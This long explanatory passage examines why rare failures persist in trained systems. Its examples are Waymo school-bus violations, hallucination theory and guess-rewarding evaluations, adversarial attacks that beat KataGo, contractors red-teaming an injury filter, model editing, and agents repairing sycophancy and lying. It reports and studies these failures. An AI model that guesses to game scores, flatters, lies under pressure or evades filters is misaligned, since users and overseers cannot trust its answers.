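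Eleven months later, the agency was still looking for the causes. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the new query is meant to identify what led to the "post-remedy reports". On the public evidence, the recall may have fixed the fault it described but left others that cause the same failure.

### Human drivers as the standard

Waymo has defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025, KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quoted Peña as saying that the November updates had brought performance around school buses to a level "better than human drivers". He repeated the claim in January. Neither statement included a rate for the cars or for people.

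Human drivers set a low standard around school buses. A national association of school transport directors estimates from surveys that drivers illegally pass them 42 million times a year. The Austin school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August 2025, compared with 19 recorded violations by Waymo's cars. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

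The Austin figures still don't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than the average driver. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3 percent of the 6,700 citations, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than about 0.3 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. The comparison is also rough, because a recorded violation is not quite the same as a mailed citation.

There is a reasonable case for holding robotaxis to the human standard. A passenger who can't take a Waymo will probably travel with a human driver, who may also pass a school bus. If robotaxis had to be perfect before they could operate, the public might lose a safer alternative. A robotaxi that passes a bus while tracking pedestrians may also be less dangerous than a driver who passes one while looking at a phone.

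But the average driver includes people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry. After one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo used a stricter comparison, a "fully attentive" human driver. It said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, the attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A fully attentive driver who knows the law would almost never drive past a flashing school bus, so Waymo's cars would have much more trouble meeting that standard in Austin.

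The previous version is a better comparison for judging an update than either kind of driver. The August release made the cars worse in a situation that earlier software had handled without this fault, which is a regression even if human drivers do worse still. Waymo seems to have accepted something like this, since its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

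Texas requires each driver to stop and remain stopped, and a person who had obeyed the rule a thousand times would still owe a fine for breaking it once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, while a software fault can repeat the same mistake across 3,067 cars until the company updates them. But Waymo could update all those cars in 12 days, and nobody can correct that many human drivers so quickly.

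No authority has said what failure rate would be acceptable. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law covers vehicle safety rather than driver conduct, and that state legislatures must deal with the conduct of computerised drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach complied with each applicable traffic law, which a comparison with human drivers doesn't show.

Limiting where or when the cars drive would reduce the risk while engineers look for the cause. Waymo did this in November 2026, after several of its cars had entered freeway construction zones. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A year earlier, Waymo had kept its cars running during school hours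 in Austin, where the school district could ask for a pause but had not obtained an order for one.

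## Why rare errors survive training: the case of birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

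Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a *hallucination*. Large models rarely misspell words or get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. They do much worse on facts that few documents mention, just as Waymo's cars failed in a situation that is rare in driving. Kalai and colleagues show that some of these errors would survive training even if every sentence in the training text were true.

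### From judging statements to writing them

Their result concerns the base model, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. That model is trained on text people wrote, with no labels marking any of it as true or false.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, as common as they are in real text, and half are errors chosen at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is more than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors, the statement counts as judged valid. The error rate in writing then has a lower limit:

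err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model writes an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of plausible errors. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term is about 0.005.
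- **δ** measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Here, δ compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it judges valid with how often those statements occur in real text.

Suppose a model has to complete statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people. Statements about each person are equally common, and real text always gives the true date. The model has learnt 800 of the dates and gives each of them a probability of 1. It has no information about the other 200 people, so for each of them it gives every one of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365.

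In the test, the threshold is 1/364. The model accepts the 800 dates it has learnt. It rejects every date for the other 200 people, including their true birthdays, because 1/365 is slightly below the threshold. Those 200 birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The statements it accepts account for 80 percent of both its own probability and real text, so δ is zero. The limit is 2 × 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.195. The model guesses for a fifth of the people and is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its actual error rate is 0.199, only a little above the limit.

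The general proof uses the same reasoning. If a model gives a true statement too little probability, the missing probability has to go to other statements. In a calibrated model, most of it goes to statements that are also below the threshold, and nearly all of those are false.

A model that answered "I don't know" for the 200 people would make no errors. But it would put a fifth of its probability on a reply that never occurs in this text, so δ would be 0.2 and the limit would fall below zero. Pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, discourages that answer. A language model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of 5.9 on an unknown birthday. A model that gave 90 percent of its probability to "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates would have a loss of 8.2.

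Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated base model produces the phrase about as often as it appears in the text and guesses the rest of the time. Measurements by OpenAI, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, provide some evidence that base models are calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

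### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows how many of the facts a model may have to state are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact no other example states. Suppose the training text states a birthday ten times: four times for Einstein, three times for Marie Curie, and once each for three people whose obituaries appeared in a local newspaper. The singleton rate is then 3/10.

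The mathematician Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new, using the share of observations seen exactly once. In the example, about 30 percent of further birthday statements should concern somebody the text has not yet mentioned. The three obituary birthdays matter because they indicate how many other people are missing from the text, even though the model may have learnt those three perfectly.

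For facts that follow no pattern, the limit on the error rate becomes

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. Kalai and colleagues summarise it by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. The exact formula gives a lower figure, especially for small collections. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ at zero:

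| Birthday statements in training (N) | Allowance for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The allowance is needed for the proof, but it doesn't mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate. For 100 million statements, that upper limit is 20.1 percent.

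Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it did not cover questions put to a model or the answer "I don't know". Both versions make the strong assumption that nothing else in the text hints at the answer. This assumption would fail, for example, for the title of a person's thesis, which is usually related to the rest of their work. The newer proof also assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, but Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when these conditions fail.

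The singleton rate doesn't explain all hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) points out that references to books and articles should have a low singleton rate, since websites and CVs repeat them. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

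The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store for such facts than a database. A model can also be badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. A model receives text as tokens, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

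### Tests that reward a guess

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual evaluations discourage developers from doing this. Most of these evaluations give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses can expect a higher score than one that admits when it doesn't know.

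OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows what their scores would be if each wrong answer cost a point:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

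"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a few extra tests for hallucination are unlikely to help while the main evaluations reward guessing. It proposes changing the main evaluations so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right, a wrong answer should lose three points. At exactly 75 percent, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3, or zero, the same as for no answer. Some school examinations have long used such penalties.

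Evaluating a model doesn't change its weights, and OpenAI agrees that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But evaluations influence which data, methods and models developers choose. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also discusses evaluations that double as training data. Their scoring becomes the reward signal, so training can reinforce a lucky guess but never an "I don't know". The paper finds the argument about guessing stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a random choice is sometimes right, than for open questions, where a model with no relevant knowledge may have almost no chance of guessing correctly.

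The evidence that scoring causes hallucinations is also indirect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. Researchers could do this by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing their errors. The incentive doesn't seem to be overwhelming, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy.

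### The price of "I don't know"

Some researchers believe hallucinations are unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a certain rate of hallucination, and that the incentive to guess raises it. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are unavoidable only for base models. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

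The example disproves a general claim of inevitability, but such a program would be useless for most of what people ask a chatbot. A useful model has to work out which of its answers are reliable, and it will sometimes withhold a right one. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues measured this cost for a simple method. The model answers a question twice, then compares its two answers and gives the first only if they agree. They tried it on SimpleQA with four models released in 2025. The percentages below follow from their published scores:

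| Model | Right, before and after (%) | Wrong, before and after (%) | No answer, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

With the method, GPT-5 gave seven fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Many users would accept that trade, but all four models would score lower on an evaluation that counts only right answers. When the researchers stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, the method raised every model's score. Without the method, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

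Later models have improved on a harder set of questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on 6,000 questions in 42 fields and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. At its release in November 2025, only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the evaluation, attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, while models from OpenAI and xAI did well because they gave more right answers.

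A model that knows more isn't necessarily more cautious. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from before October 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, but scored only 20, so it must have answered about 37 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 6 percent unanswered.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, with about 22 percent wrong and 10 percent unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher overall score, 54 compared with 46, although its published rates imply that it gets about 59 percent right and about 5 percent wrong.

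Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so a model can get a low rate by declining most questions. Argon's overall score isn't among the top three, which implies that it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. These figures support the claim that a model can make far fewer errors without knowing more. They also show that the best models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer, a difference that would be mostly invisible from accuracy alone.

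### What an average hides

No training method could have taught DeepSeek-V3 a birthday that its training text didn't contain. Other rare errors survive even though the training data includes the right answer. One reason is that training reduces the average error over all examples, so an example's influence depends on how common it is.

Suppose one kind of example makes up a millionth of the training data, and the model's loss on it is 10, compared with an average of 2. Cutting the loss on those examples to zero would lower the average by only 0.00001. Cutting the loss on the other examples by a tenth of a percent would lower it by 0.002, or 200 times as much.

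The average also doesn't measure harm. If a car's software misjudges a school bus and a parked van by the same amount, both errors add the same amount to the loss. Engineers can give school buses more weight or include them more often in the training data, but only if they already know school buses need attention. Most evaluations are averages too, so they are no better than the loss at revealing a rare failure.

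Still, a network may learn a rare example even though it has little influence on the average. The spam filter had only four weights, so lowering the score of one message also lowered the score of another. A network with billions of weights can often learn a rare example without much effect on the rest. Once it handles the common examples well, most of the remaining loss comes from the unusual ones, and with further training it can reduce that loss by learning them individually.

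### Memorising the long tail

Large networks learn individual examples. Image-recognition networks typically give the right label for 95 to 100 percent of the pictures they were trained on, but often for only 50 to 80 percent of new ones. They can learn most of the labels in a large photo collection even when researchers assign the labels at random. Feldman (2019) offers an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. He counts an example's label as memorised if the network gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so without it.

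Feldman starts by observing that real data have a *long tail*. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and distances, and a few of these combinations are common while a great many are rare. He gives the example of 50,000 kinds of picture, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a random sample of 50,000 pictures, about 17 percent will be the only one of their kind.

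By Turing's estimate, about 17 percent of new pictures will then belong to kinds that were not in the sample. With ten equally common labels, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so even the best possible method will be wrong on about 15 percent of new pictures. Feldman calculates that a network that fails to learn the one-off examples will be wrong on about 7 percent more.

Some examples that appear only once in the training data belong to kinds that will turn up again, and learning those improves the network's answers. Others are so rare that they will probably never recur. A single picture isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the network can learn the useful examples only by memorising both.

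The network must also memorise some mistakes. If a picture with a wrong label is one of thousands of its kind, the correctly labelled ones outweigh it. If it is the only one, nothing in the data contradicts the label, so the network learns the wrong answer for that kind of picture. A tester would need another picture of the same rare kind to notice the fault.

Preventing memorisation reduces accuracy. *Differentially private* training limits the influence of any one example to protect the people whose data is used. In experiments that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on a harder set of images. His theory also explains why accuracy can fall most for less common groups of people, whose examples are more likely to be one of a kind.

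Feldman's theory assumes that the label of a rare example is hard to infer from the rest of the data. Birthdays fit this assumption almost perfectly, since no other birthday helps to predict a missing one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, calls it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation may be more useful than Feldman's argument implies, because a model may be able to combine rare things it has memorised.

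### Behaviour that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can miss a rare failure because it scores only the answers the model produces during training. Suppose a model does something harmful in one answer out of a million. The probability that this appears at least once in 100,000 rollouts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10 percent. Even a well-designed reward signal therefore has about a 90 percent chance of never scoring the behaviour. If the released model then writes 100 million answers, the behaviour will occur about 100 times.

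Even if the error appears in one of 100,000 rollouts, training may not correct it. A low score makes that particular answer less likely, but training also adjusts the same weights for all the other rollouts.

A rate of one in a million can also be an average over very different prompts. The model might fail half the time on one unusual request that makes up one in 500,000 conversations. Engineers who test that request would probably see the failure within a few rollouts, but they could run many thousands of ordinary prompts without seeing it. Choosing varied prompts can therefore matter more than running a large number of them. Developers can train directly on a failure once someone has found it, although the correction may not extend to similar prompts.

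Training can still change behaviour that it never samples. For example, OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality made mentions of goblins more common in other conversations. Similarly, penalising one kind of harmful answer may make a related kind less likely, but it could also make another kind more likely, and neither change would show up in the reward.

The same limitation affects abstention. If a model almost never writes "I don't know" during training, a reward for admitting ignorance has hardly anything to reinforce. Developers can get around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples of such answers.

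### Equally good models that fail differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in ways the test doesn't measure. That test uses examples held back at random from the same collection as the training data, so it contains few cases that are rare in that collection and none that are missing from it.

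The researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on the same photographs. The networks differed only in the seed, and therefore in their starting weights and the other random choices made during training. The researchers then tested them on ordinary photographs, on distorted copies of those photographs from an existing benchmark called ImageNet-C, and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

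| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, their accuracy varied about 24 times as much, so two networks could easily differ by 5 points. A network's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the distorted images. Networks with similar scores can also make different errors. On average, two networks disagreed on about 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those in ObjectNet.

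The seed accounts for only a small part of the problem with pixelated images. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points on average, and even the best of the 50 networks would not have recovered most of that loss. A larger type of network, trained on far more images, averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Its accuracy varied less than that of the ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images, but more on low-contrast ones.

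Wolfram's Turing machine that adds one correctly until it reaches 63 is a simpler case of the same problem. Nobody has a rule for images that would let them prove a network is always right, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend separate *stress tests* for each kind of behaviour that matters. Their results suggest engineers can select for such behaviour without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

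Underspecification also complicates repairs. If engineers retrain a model with the same data and code but a new seed, one rare failure may disappear and another appear while the average score stays the same.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training, but their accuracy varied significantly more on images from a new type. A clinic that used the new camera could not have told from the standard test which version to choose.

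## Whether repairs hold: a Go program, a violence filter and edited facts

Suppose the programmer who repaired `is_leap` had been in a hurry and had changed the line to this:

```python
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 2100
```

The pension schedule would be right, and the test `assert not is_leap(2100)` would pass. But the function would still give the wrong answer for 2200, 2300 and 2500, and any colleague who read the line would notice that the change fixed only the reported case.

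Engineers often repair a trained system by adding its failures to the training data. They can't tell from the new weights whether the system has learnt a general rule or only the examples, so they have to test it on cases that the repair didn't include. Researchers have run such tests on a Go program, a filter for violent text and language models with edited facts.

### The ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

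In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learnt by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches possible continuations before choosing a move.

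Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. At first it won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer Go give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. KataGo, playing without search, passed before it had cleared such stones away. The opponent then passed too, and won 99.9 percent of the games.

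The researchers repaired this with a written rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own secure territory. KataGo's rules define such territory exactly, so the repair covers every position, including untested ones. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the repaired KataGo, and this opponent found a different fault. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and protect the ring, but KataGo's network rates the position as safe and puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the opponent captures the whole ring.

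This opponent won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, more than it needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the opponent plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo had probably met few such rings in games against itself, so its training had little chance to correct the mistake.

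The fault also extends beyond a single sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 percent of the time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the ring attack as harder to defend against than the passing trick, which the team could patch by hand.

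### New attacks on three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the fault through training. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of the games that KataGo played against itself started from positions with a ring in progress. By May 2023, the repair seemed to have worked. KataGo beat the original opponent in 94 percent of 2,000 games without any search, and in all 50 games when it searched just 32 positions per move.

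Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the repaired KataGo. The opponent won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence in two later versions of KataGo. The December 2023 version, with more than twice as much training on rings, never lost to the original opponent but lost 65 percent of its games to a retrained one. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training data. The researchers retrained the opponent again, and it won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

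They also found a failure that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. An opponent that exploited this won 91 percent of games against the December version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well when it searched more deeply.

The researchers' own defence automated this contest. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo learnt to win more than 95 percent of games against the opponent it had just trained on. The researchers then trained an early version of the original opponent against the final KataGo. That opponent learnt to win 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

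A third possibility was that the fault came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original opponent, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5 percent of games against it, rising to 78 percent after further training. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play.

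| Defence | Games won by the original opponent (%) | Games won by a newly trained opponent (%) | Positions searched per move against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | – | – |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 0 | 65 | 4,096 |
| More positions in training, May 2024 | – | 56 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few | 81 | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | 78 | 65,536 |

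The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The opponent that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The undefended program lost almost every game at that level of search. But another opponent, the last of the nine-round series, still won 42 percent at 65,536 positions. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports a similar effect for the December 2023 version, against which the retrained opponent's win rate fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

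Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Building that collection is the difficult part, because in the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. KataGo had thousands of examples of the ring and still failed when its shape or the stones inside it changed, whereas a human novice can defend against every version after a short explanation.

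### A filter for injuries in stories

Wang's opponents were programs that could play huge numbers of games. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had people search for failures instead. The team, mostly from the research organisation Redwood Research, wanted a system that would continue a story without any of its characters being injured.

One language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A second model, the filter, scores how likely the new sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. The system fails when the filter accepts a sentence that contains an injury.

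The researchers trained the first filter on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They then asked contractors to write snippets that contained an injury but that the filter scored low. This produced 1,492 training examples, which the language model GPT-3 paraphrased into another 12,514. Contractors produced a further 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. Contractors also labelled the new examples, some of which turned out to be harmless. Each time the team added a batch to the training data, it removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so that any improvement could not come from having more data.

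| | First filter | Filter trained on all the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected (%) | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| Average time to find a new failure by hand (minutes) | 20 | 44 |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool (minutes) | 13 | 26 |

On ordinary snippets, the repair made no measurable difference. Both filters missed about 0.08 percent of the injuries, and two cases are too few to show whether the repair helped or hurt. Much of this reliability came from the strict threshold. The team rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2 percent, including a quarter of the harmless ones. This matters little in a story generator, which can always write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A spam filter could not be this strict, because discarding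 a quarter of its users' genuine mail would make it useless.

After the repair, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, which shows that the repair went beyond the examples in the training data. In the main comparison, they worked on a randomly chosen filter each day and didn't know which one it was. The failures they found also became milder. In the worst of ten failures sampled from the final filter, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too.

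However, the researchers found more explicit injuries when they attacked the final filter themselves, so the contractors' examples may have been milder partly because of how they searched. Most snippets that got past the final filter also got past the earlier ones, so training had failed to remove these faults rather than introduced them. As in ordinary software, the remaining faults took longer to find, but a 26-minute search would do little to deter someone determined to get a violent sentence through.

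### Changing one fact in the weights

Adding examples does not control which weights training changes. In *model editing*, researchers try to find the weights responsible for one fact and change those, which is closer to how a programmer repairs a line of code.

Suppose a language model gives the wrong answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The right answer is Horacio Coppola. A well-known method called ROME is based on the idea that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table. When the model reads Stern's name, it computes a list of numbers, *k*, as the key. The layer multiplies *k* by its table of weights, *W*, and the result, *Wk*, carries information about Stern to later layers.

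An editor first finds a layer with a strong influence on the answer, by disrupting the model's internal activity and restoring it one part at a time. The next step is to calculate a result, *v*, that would make the model answer "Horacio Coppola". The editor then changes the weights so that the key *k* produces *v*. In simplified form, the new weights are

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

where k·k is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *k*. With these weights, the layer's result for any other key *x* changes by (k·x)/(k·k) times the change made for Stern. If *x* has nothing in common with *k*, this fraction is zero and the result stays the same. If the fraction is 0.1, a tenth of the change for Stern spills over into what the model retrieves for someone else. The full version of ROME adjusts the formula to disturb typical keys as little as possible, but it can't protect all of them.

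Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested ROME and five other methods on questions that three open language models had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates close to 100 percent. Yang and colleagues repeated the usual test and then one that is closer to ordinary use. These are the results for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights:

| Method | Usual test (%) | Realistic test (%) | Realistic test, reworded question (%) | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits (%) |
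|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 61 | 56 | 53 |
| ROME | 96 | 59 | 41 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 55 | 45 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 94 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| WISE | 100 | 22 | 12 | 20 |
| GRACE | 98 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 97 | 38.5 | 33 | 12 |

The usual test gives an edited model help that no user could provide, by supplying the correct earlier tokens at each step of the answer, whatever the model would have written itself. If the model would begin its answer with "Pablo", the test supplies "Horacio" and then checks whether "Coppola" comes next. The test also stops the answer at the length of the correct one. One edited model gave the date of April Fools' Day as 1 April, as intended, but then claimed that the day ended at noon on 2 April, which the usual test would have cut off.

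Yang and colleagues removed each kind of help in turn on a newer model, Llama 3, to measure its effect. ROME's success rate started at 98.5 percent. It dropped to 93.0 percent when ordinary instructions came before the question, and to 85.1 percent when the model had to continue from its own output. Using another language model to judge the answer, instead of counting matching tokens, lowered the rate to 78.3 percent. When the model also had to end the answer itself, the rate was 55.6 percent.

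A company that relied on editing would need to make many corrections over time. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across the three models was about 9 percent. In a smaller test with MEMIT, the model lost facts from the first batch of 20 edits as later batches were applied. The kind of spillover shown in the formula above probably contributes, because each new edit slightly changes the results for earlier keys.

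The exceptions had other problems. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, kept 53 percent of its edits on Llama 2 but preserved only 7 percent of the unrelated knowledge that the researchers checked. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated knowledge, but almost none of its edits appeared in realistic answers. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights and may not hold for larger models or newer methods. Yang and colleagues did not test giving the model the correct fact along with the question, a simpler remedy that they think may work better.

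### Ten failures reduced by automated researchers

The best evidence that a repair can work beyond the examples used to make it comes from a more recent paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The behaviours included sycophancy, lying under pressure, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests.

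For each behaviour, a team of five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour. The agents then saw only the scores and tried again, for up to two days. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and they could not see the test questions or train on them.

Between three and five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the repair had closed:

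share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model behaves well in 40 percent of cases before the repair and 70 percent afterwards, the repair has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the score is zero, so the agents gained nothing from a method that worked on only one set of examples.

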